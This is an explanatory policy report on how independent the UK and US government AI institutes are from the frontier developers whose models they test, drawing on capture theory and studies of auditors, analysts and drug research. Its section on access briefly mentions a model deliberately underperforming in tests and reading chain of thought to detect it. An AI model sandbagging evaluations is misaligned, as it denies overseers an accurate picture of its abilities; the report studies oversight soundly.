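# How independent government AI institutes are from the AI developers they test

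## The institutes, the developers and what each needs from the other

AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test the most advanced AI models and study their risks. A few companies, called frontier developers, build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Institute staff try to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, whether it can carry out long chains of actions without human control, and how well its safeguards (the developer's measures to stop it from giving harmful help) withstand attack. In most countries, institutes can test a model before its public release only if the developer agrees.

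*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a government AI institute by autumn 2024: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government institutions whose mandate is limited to the safety of advanced AI and which have no regulatory powers. Unlike them, the EU AI Office also regulates the AI market across the EU. Most of the evidence on independence concerns the UK and US institutes, which have the longest record and the closest relations with developers.

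### Names and powers

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), on 14 February 2025.

The US government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In autumn 2026 the center was renamed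 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 uses the term "super intelligence", and other agencies are adopting it too. NASA is rewording its public material, according to the updated version of Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?* By late November the center's new name appeared on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft testing guidance.

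Neither institute licenses models or has the power to block a release. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American institute's mandate as resting on "voluntary agreements" with developers. The British position had not changed by 2026, when the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to halt deployment.

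### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before the public can use it. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described their procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, about a year into the work. Some of what they described was still an aim.

Before the model arrives, staff write the test questions and tasks, the scoring rules, the baselines (how human experts, novices or earlier models perform) and a draft of the report. Research directors and outside advisers review all of it. The institute calls this preregistration, after the scientific practice of fixing a method before seeing the data. It does this mainly to save time, since the release may be days or weeks away. Preregistration also makes it harder to drop a test quietly after an awkward result, but this protection is weak unless someone outside the institute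 can read the plan.

The developer then opens access for a limited period. Inside the institute, only people on a named list may know about the test, and both the company and the test have code names. The institute wants the developer to promise not to log what the testers type, because a company that could read the questions could prepare later models for them, and the scores would mean little.

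Testing proceeds in tiers, starting with automated tests. In some, the model answers questions and another AI model grades the answers against experts' rubrics. In others, the model acts as an agent, for example by hunting for a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggest a relevant jump in ability, staff spend another week or two using tailored methods to draw out the model's skills and trying new attacks on its safeguards. The most worrying results lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They sometimes also lead to trials that compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search.

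Institute staff report their results to the developer before release so that it can fix the problems they found. The developer then decides whether to launch. Some results later appear in the institute's own publications or in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and tests at release. Others stay private. The UK institute's founding paper committed it only to sharing results "as appropriate". Araujo and colleagues found that by autumn 2024 the UK was the only first-wave country to have published significant work on concrete evaluations.

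The institute and the developer therefore each control part of the testing. The institute chooses which risks to test for, writes the tests and scores them. The developer decides whether to allow a test at all, when it starts, how long it lasts and which version of the model the testers see.

### What a tester can conclude from each kind of access

The choice of version matters a great deal. The most limited arrangement is black-box access, in which the tester sends queries through an interface and reads the outputs without seeing the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. If the tester uses the public interface, it is examining a finished product with all its safeguards running.

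Suppose such a product refuses 95 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. The tester has learned that it usually refuses when someone asks in that way, but not whether the underlying model can answer them or what a more patient attacker would get out of it. Successful attempts are more informative than failed ones, because one correct and dangerous answer proves that the model can give it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that limits on the number of queries may leave the tester with too few results to be statistically significant.

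A "helpful-only" model is a version without the trained tendency to refuse requests, and developers can supply it with the separate filters, called classifiers, switched off. Testers can then estimate how much the model could do for a malicious user if every safeguard failed. UK AISI asks for this version alongside the one that will go on sale because comparing them helps distinguish how dangerous the model's abilities are from how much of that danger the safeguards hold back. A single score combines the two. Without the helpful-only version, staff must break the safeguards before they can measure the abilities behind them, which uses up limited testing time.

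Even a helpful-only model can score below its real ability because it misunderstood the task or because it is underperforming on purpose, a possibility that UK AISI raised for future systems. Testers can better distinguish these cases from a real lack of ability if they can read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text in which it works through a problem. The chain of thought can also reveal dangerous reasoning that never appears in the final answer. Some developers might go further and allow grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning (additional training on the tester's own data) and a partial view of the model's internal states. A determined attacker may also be able to fine-tune the model, so testers who don't may underestimate the risk.

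Internal documents and conversations with the developer's engineers also help an institute check its own testing. UK AISI asks for the company's own test results, its best techniques for drawing out the model's abilities and its plans for safeguards. If the company's testers got a much higher score than the institute's did, the institute knows its own methods fell short. The documents also let it check the company's public claims about safety. A tester who can only query the model can contradict a claim by finding a counterexample, but can seldom confirm one.

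### The exchange

The British founding paper stated the institute's main need: its evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems". The leading companies had promised the earlier taskforce priority access, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. Access is of little use without time, technical detail from the people who built the model, and staff who can design a hard test. Such staff are scarce and the companies want them too, so in the founding paper the government looked to the companies for temporary loans of staff.

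Developers get several things in return. Institute staff find weaknesses that a company's own teams have missed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states, and a company cannot judge some national-security risks well without it. A government test makes a company's safety claims more credible. Cooperation also earns goodwill, which is particularly valuable in Washington, where the US institute is industry's main government contact for testing and is tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Companies evidently think cooperation is worthwhile, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in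 2026 (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Institutes depend on developers more than the reverse. A developer that falls out with one institute can take its model to another government's testers or to a non-profit evaluator, though it would lose the first institute's classified expertise. But an institute can get an unreleased model only from its developer. If the developer refuses, the institute can still test the public version after launch. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's consent, because anyone can download them. CAISI evaluated two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in 2026. But the AI Security Institute estimates that those models match the cyber abilities of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, so an institute that had to rely on open models would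 learn of new cyber dangers months late.

However, a developer that wants a government institute's endorsement has some interest in the institute's independence, because a test adds credibility only while outsiders believe the testers would report bad news. It is much less certain how strong that interest is when the results are bad.

### Independence and capture

Independence is an institute's ability to choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without needing the consent of those affected. Those affected include the institute's own government as well as companies, and the government may also have reasons to want a finding kept quiet. Capture is the steady shift of a public body's work towards the interests of the industry it deals with and away from the public's. An institute that needs permission to test each model lacks independence but may still report honestly on all it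 sees, while a regulator with full legal powers may still be captured if it comes to see things as its industry does.

Arguments about whether an institute is independent often run together three separate questions:

- **Can it find a problem?** This depends on access, time, computing power and skill.
- **May it publish what it finds?** This depends on agreements with developers, secrecy rules and the institute's political superiors.
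- **Does it want to?** This depends on what its staff and leaders stand to gain or lose, including future access and future jobs.

Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others. The dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI found show that it can find problems, but not whether it would publish a finding that embarrassed a partner. Silence is even harder to interpret. When an institute publishes nothing critical about a model, the model may be sound, the test may have been too shallow, a contract may forbid publication, or someone may have decided that criticism was not worth a dispute. The remedies also differ. A law that compels access would help an institute find problems only if it was willing to look for them.

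### The early case for institutes without regulatory power

The first studies of the institutes largely treated their lack of regulatory power as an advantage. Araujo and colleagues argued that it spared the institutes a regulator's procedural burdens and much of the political conflict around AI, which kept them small, quick and attractive to experts. It also left them better placed to work with companies, which in the UK and the US had agreed to give them private access to models before release. Araujo and colleagues thought that government institutes might be at less risk of capture than a body set up by industry, because the public interest would guide their agenda.

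The same study also records the opposite worry, that close relations between officials and leading companies might distort oversight, especially where it rests on voluntary commitments that the companies wrote themselves. Friendly voluntary arrangements might also reduce support for binding rules. The study recommends that institutes be transparent, keep to technical work and leave regulation to other agencies, but it acknowledges that a single agency with both expertise and legal power might write sounder rules.

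Their explanation of why companies cooperate points to a weakness in the optimistic case. Government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, they wrote, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. If so, the institutes' bargaining position depended on companies expecting a regulator that did not yet exist, and would weaken if they stopped expecting one. The study also dates from October 2024, when the oldest institute was less than a year old, so it could not draw on much experience of serious disagreement. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had concluded that voluntary cooperation had made valuable work possible but guaranteed neither access to new models before release nor any action when the government and the company disagreed about a model's safety.

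## What theories of capture predict about an institute that depends on access

Economists and lawyers developed theories of capture by studying regulators, which set prices, license firms and enforce rules. Most AI institutes do none of these things, so the theories only partly apply to them.

### Stigler: industries acquire their regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that applies to them and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments have a power to coerce that companies lack, and an industry can use it to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. In return it gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions.

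Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. States with longer rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railroads less, allowed heavier trucks. So did states with many farm trucks or good roads. A second test, on when states began to license various occupations, gave much weaker results.

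An institute that cannot license or block a model can offer developers little of what Stigler's industries wanted from regulators. It can still give a developer credibility, or give legislators a reason to think binding rules are unnecessary. Stigler's theory would fit much better if governments made testing a condition of selling a model, since large developers might then favor tests that small competitors could not afford. His advice to reformers already applies. He thought it was pointless to preach to the officials who regulated the railroads, and that reformers had to change the officials' political support and reward them for something other than serving the railroads.

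### Carpenter and Moss: proof of intent and effect

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected that an industry may gain from a rule by coincidence, by mistake or because the rule serves the public too. They count a repeated shift of regulation towards an industry's interests as capture only if the industry brought it about by its own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

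- state what the public interest was, in terms that others could refute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard may miss some real cases. An 1892 letter that scholars have often quoted as proof of capture doesn't meet the standard, because it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged.

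Read literally, this definition covers regulation, so it excludes a body that only tests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a wider definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms", which would include testing. The public interest is also harder to define for an institute. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested judging it by the statutes Congress has passed. An institute without a detailed statute can be judged only by its founding documents, and a promise to share results "as appropriate" is so vague that it would be hard to break.

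Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new regime. An institute that softened its reports but got developers to repair dangerous faults would probably be a case of weak capture. An institute whose reports gave people false confidence in unsafe models could be worse than having no institute.

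### Kwak and Wagner: capture without corruption

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tried to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crisis that began in 2007. In 2003, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed to exempt those banks from more state laws. Most of the individually written comments opposed the plan, but the agency adopted its main provisions. Kwak argued that officials can come to favor an industry without bribes or hopes of a job, because they are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks and people whose status they respect.

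This theory requires only that officials deal regularly with an industry, so it applies fully to an institute. Kwak cites Adair Turner, then chair of the UK's financial regulator, who used "cognitive capture" to describe supervisors' tendency to work with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing the rules. That tendency is less useful as a warning sign at an AI institute, because helping developers fix problems is part of the job.

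Cultural capture is also hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that it is difficult to distinguish from ideology, since officials may simply believe in the policies they choose. An accident also would not prove that an institute made a bad decision when it judged a model's risks acceptable, because the judgment might have been reasonable on the evidence it had.

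*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can dominate rule-making by supplying too much information. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule. Well-funded companies can send so many comments, memoranda and petitions that overstretched staff give way and poorer groups drop out. This can happen even when officials try to resist and the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

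An institute testing a model usually has too little information rather than too much. Wagner's theory fits better when the American institute drafts testing guidance and invites comments, because large companies can afford to submit more comments.

### What AI policy experts reported

To learn which kinds of influence AI companies use, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.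 The full list has 15 channels, including the "revolving door" of staff moving between government and industry. These are nine of them:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, measures and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials and speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
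| Information management | Withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favors to politicians and their staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

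Agenda-setting and information management are the forms of influence most relevant to an institute. Companies set the agenda partly by choosing how to measure safety, and an institute might adopt a developer's measures simply because they already exist. Information management includes controlling access, which an institute depends on. The interviews gave less support to Kwak's idea of group identity, because no interviewee suggested that officials identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with finance.

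The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any decision. The sample was small and not random, and the questions were about American AI policy in general. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured that policy. Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, calling the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

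Wei and colleagues also left out private threats because they considered them less relevant in the United States. This is a serious gap for an institute, because a developer's threat to withhold its next model can be implicit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluation of AI relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely control what evaluators test and what becomes public.

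### An illustration: when to publish a critical report

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fear of losing access could affect an institute. Suppose the institute has found a fault in a model and values publishing a critical report at 4. It expects the developer to offer 8 more models for early testing and values each test at 1. Let *p* be the chance that the developer ends access because of the report.

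If the institute stays silent, it keeps future tests worth 8. If it publishes, it gains 4 and keeps future tests worth 8(1 − *p*) on average. Publishing is better when

4 + 8(1 − *p*) > 8, which means *p* < 1/2.

At a 60% chance of losing access, publishing is worth 7.2 and staying silent is worth 8. An institute that cared only about public safety might therefore stay silent, and the public would not get the report. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because the developer need not threaten anyone or even know about the decision.

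The pressure is greatest on findings of moderate importance. The institute would publish a report worth more than 8 even if the developer were certain to retaliate, but a 25% risk of retaliation is enough to deter it from publishing a report worth 2. The institute also becomes more cautious when it has more future tests to lose. With 16 at stake instead of 8, it would publish the original report only if *p* were below one quarter.

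If a law guaranteed access, *p* would fall to zero and the institute would gain from publishing any report with some value. But the law would also have to protect the quality of access. An angry developer might still allow less time for testing or supply a less useful version of its model. If that left each test worth only 0.4, the institute would lose 4.8 by publishing, which is more than the report is worth.

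The developer's reputation can also protect the institute. Suppose that avoiding future criticism by refusing access is worth 3 units to the developer. It gains if nobody else notices the refusal, but if the refusal does 5 units of damage to its reputation, it loses 2 overall. An institute that knows this has much less to fear. This protection works only if customers, investors or legislators hear about the refusal and care.

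The calculation also assumes that a future test is worth the same whether or not the institute can publish what it finds. If half of a test's value depends on that freedom, 8 tests with unpublishable findings are worth only as much as 4 with publishable ones. The institute would then do just as well to publish the critical report and lose every future test.

### An illustration: true reports that mislead

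An institute can also mislead the public without publishing anything false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it obtains 50 results that are good for the developer and 50 that are bad, and publishes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

| | Good results | Bad results | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Unpublished | 5 | 35 | 87.5% |

Someone who reads every report would conclude that a quarter of results are bad, when the true share is half. The bias comes from the difference between the two publication rates. If the institute published 60% of each kind, the same number of reports would appear and half of them would be bad. The bias would be the same whatever the institute's motive, even if it withheld bad results only because they described how to build a weapon.

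A reader who knew these rates, and knew that the institute had tested a model without publishing the result, could put the chance of a bad result at 87.5%. The chance is lower if the reader doesn't know whether the model was tested. Suppose there are another 100 models that the institute never tested, and half of them would also have done badly. Then only about 61% of all the models without a published result are bad ones.

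### Signs that distinguish capture from honest agreement

An institute may agree with a developer because the developer is right, so a friendly report or working relationship proves little about capture. Better evidence is how the institute's behavior changes when a result is unwelcome or when it no longer needs the developer.

| What to compare | Under honest agreement | Under capture |
|---|---|---|
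| Planned tests and published results | Good and bad results appear at similar rates | Bad results are missing more often |
| Time from test to publication | Similar for good and bad results | Bad results appear later, often after the model's release |
| Drafts before and after the developer's comments | Edits correct errors or remove dangerous details | Edits soften conclusions without new evidence |
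| Partners' models and models that anyone can download | Similar faults get similar wording and prominence | Partners get gentler treatment |
| Tests before and after a dispute | Changes follow new evidence about risks | The institute drops the tests that caused trouble |
| Results from testers who do not need the developer's consent | Differences go in both directions | The institute is regularly more favorable |
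| Reports before and after access becomes secure | Little change in tone | Criticism increases |

None of these signs is enough alone to establish capture. An institute might treat a foreign open-weight model more harshly because its government sees the model's maker as a rival, which would show political pressure rather than dependence on domestic developers. Outside testers may reach different results because they had less time or a different version of the model. Several of the comparisons require test plans and drafts that institutes usually keep private. The case for capture is stronger when several signs appear together and the evidence about risk has not changed.

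The theories predict that an institute that depends on developers will be under pressure to choose tests they will accept and to avoid reports they would resent, but they don't predict how strong that pressure will be. The threshold of one half follows entirely from the invented values of 4 and 8, and a real institute's values could put it almost anywhere. In the conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the more extreme diagnoses of capture. Estimating the strength of the pressure requires observation, such as field experiments on auditors in other industries.

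## Experiments and studies on inspectors in other industries

There appear to be no experiments on the independence of AI institutes. There are so few institutes and frontier developers that a randomized trial would have little to compare. Evidence on how dependence changes what inspectors report therefore comes from other industries. A trial with pollution auditors provides the strongest causal evidence. Studies of financial analysts and drug research provide weaker causal evidence, but their settings are in some ways closer to an AI institute's.

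### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

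Audit prices suggested that the system was failing anyway, with some auditors probably inventing readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

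- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose or dismiss its auditor.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- **Re-checking:** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonus:** In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

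Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. For particles in smoke, auditors in the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

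| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system's incentives, so the improvement did not depend on more honest firms joining.

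About six months after the last audits, the researchers themselves measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates the trial's finding on air.

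The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave plants just over the limit little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under one and a half times the limit.

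The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state.

AI institutes mostly avoid the payment problem seen in Gujarat. Developers generally do not pay institutes for tests, so an institute loses no fee by reporting bad results. Individual testers may still have money at stake, since *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies.

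The plants' freedom to replace a strict auditor is more relevant, because a developer can also take its next model to a different tester. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for audits of AI systems, draws on research about auditors to argue that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay for the audit.

Re-checking would be harder to do in AI testing. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it can repeat a test of an unreleased model only if the developer supplies the same version. Two competent teams may also get different scores because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Proving that an institute had understated a danger would therefore be harder than proving that an auditor had invented a reading.

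The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI institutes. Plants cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, and most institutes cannot punish anyone. An institute's honest report could change a developer's behavior only through publicity, another agency or the developer's own concern about the risk.

Reputation might make institutes more reliable than Gujarat's auditors. There are only a few government institutes, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have better reasons to be accurate in a market with few competitors. But they add that even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reporting has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight.

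### Financial analysts and access to managers

Financial analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether investors should buy or sell the shares. The companies they rate do not normally pay them, although they may pay the analysts' employers for other work. But company managers can give an analyst useful information or withhold it, which makes analysts the closest parallel to an institute that needs a developer's models.

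*Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) tested whether managers give more information to analysts who issue favorable recommendations. If they do, an analyst's earnings forecasts should become more accurate relative to other analysts' after a favorable recommendation. The study compared forecast accuracy before and after roughly 20,000 recommendations issued from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who upgraded a company gained more accuracy than those who downgraded one. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), Matsumoto listed ways managers can shut analysts out, such as barring them from meetings, ignoring their phone calls and refusing their questions.

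In October 2000 a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure began prohibiting companies from giving important information to selected analysts or investors before everyone else. Chen and Matsumoto found the advantage for favorable analysts before the rule took effect but not after. They had less than two years of data from after the change, so they might have missed a smaller advantage.

Later studies found favoritism that the rule didn't prevent. On conference calls about quarterly results, managers can choose which analysts ask questions. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) used transcripts from after the rule took effect and found that analysts with more favorable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company got fewer chances to ask, but only if they were less prestigious.

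In *Casting Conference Calls*, Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2025) estimated the size of this effect in American calls from 2003 to 2015. On average, an analyst covering a company had a 38% chance of asking a question on a given call. Each step up a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy" raised the chance by about 6 percentage points. Analysts who asked more negative questions were also less likely to get a turn on later calls.

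Cohen and colleagues could not directly rule out that enthusiastic analysts might simply ask to speak more often, because neither the companies nor the largest call provider would say who had asked for a turn. But they found that the preference for friendly analysts was stronger when managers had more to hide. The gap in ratings between analysts who spoke and those who did not was 20% larger at companies that had only just met earnings forecasts. Companies with a larger gap also had worse earnings news later, except after calls on which managers had taken questions until nobody had any left. This pattern is hard to explain by the analysts' enthusiasm alone.

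A court case showed how much the disclosure rule depended on enforcement. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, lost its first attempt to enforce the rule in court, against the software company Siebel Systems. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, compared the year before the decision with the year after. Analysts' reports moved share prices by an extra 0.09 percentage points a day after the decision, as would be expected if managers were telling analysts more in private. By comparison, public announcements by the same companies moved prices by 0.76%.

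Foreign companies that were exempt from the rule showed no significant change, which makes a general market trend an unlikely cause. The increase was also larger when analysts mentioned a recent meeting with managers. It lasted about four years and faded after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. The study measured private disclosure in general, not whether companies punished critical analysts, but it suggests that a rule on fair access loses much of its effect once companies stop expecting enforcement.

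These studies make it more plausible that a developer would penalize an unwelcome report. They are a reason to set the chance of losing access above zero in the earlier calculation about when to publish, though they don't show how high it should be. They also suggest that a developer might worsen an institute's access instead of ending it, because the analysts who displeased managers were mostly given less information or allowed fewer questions. Outsiders would find worse access harder to notice than a refusal.

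Losing access would probably hurt an institute more than an analyst. An analyst who is out of favor can still read the company's accounts and listen to its calls, but an institute has no public substitute for an unreleased model. However, a government institute may be better protected from losing access because it resembles Mayew's prestigious analysts, who kept their place on calls after downgrading a company.

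The studies provide much less evidence about how inspectors respond to the threat. Matsumoto thought that analysts who expected to lose information might be less inclined to publish a negative report, but the accuracy of their forecasts cannot show how many such reports they held back. A study of institutes that looked only at published evaluations would also miss any that were held back.

### Company-sponsored drug research

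Drug companies often pay for or carry out the studies that test their own products. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common in both groups, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in sponsored studies. The range beside each ratio shows the statistical uncertainty.

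| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The result on harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions.

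Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so poor technique does not explain the difference. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship causes a bias that these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways this could happen, including how researchers frame the question, design the study and word the conclusions. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak competitor, so that even a well-run trial produces an accurate but flattering result.

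The evidence is observational, so sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference. Companies may prefer to pay for studies of products they already expect to do well. That would explain some of the favorable results, but not easily explain why conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies.

These findings matter most for AI institutes when their staff write research with a developer's staff. The developer may help choose the question, supply the model and comment on the draft, all of which can shape a paper without any payment. The effect may well be weaker than in drug research, because the government pays the institute's staff and the developer does not own the study. The findings apply less to evaluations that an institute designs and writes up alone.

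The drug studies also show why good methods don't prove that joint research is unbiased. A paper on a developer's safeguards could report every experiment correctly but omit the attack most likely to succeed. Outsiders would need to know who chose the attacks and whether the developer could veto any. They could more easily check whether the paper's conclusions understate the weaknesses reported in its results.

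## What the agreements between institutes and developers say

Institutes usually get models under a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a statement, usually not legally binding, of how two parties intend to cooperate. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the US and UK governments announced ten agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Only three, all British, appear to have a public text. These deal mostly with public services, science and investment, and don't cover the points that matter most for independence, such as whether a developer may read a report before the institute publishes it.

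### The US agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described each as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. The notice doesn't mention legal force, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as non-binding.

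The notice doesn't define a "major" model or specify who decides which models count, so a company might treat a significant upgrade as minor. It sets no minimum testing time, so access granted the day before launch would still be "prior to" release. It doesn't mention a helpful-only version, and it describes feedback to the companies but no public reports. The MoUs may cover these points, but NIST does not appear to have published them.

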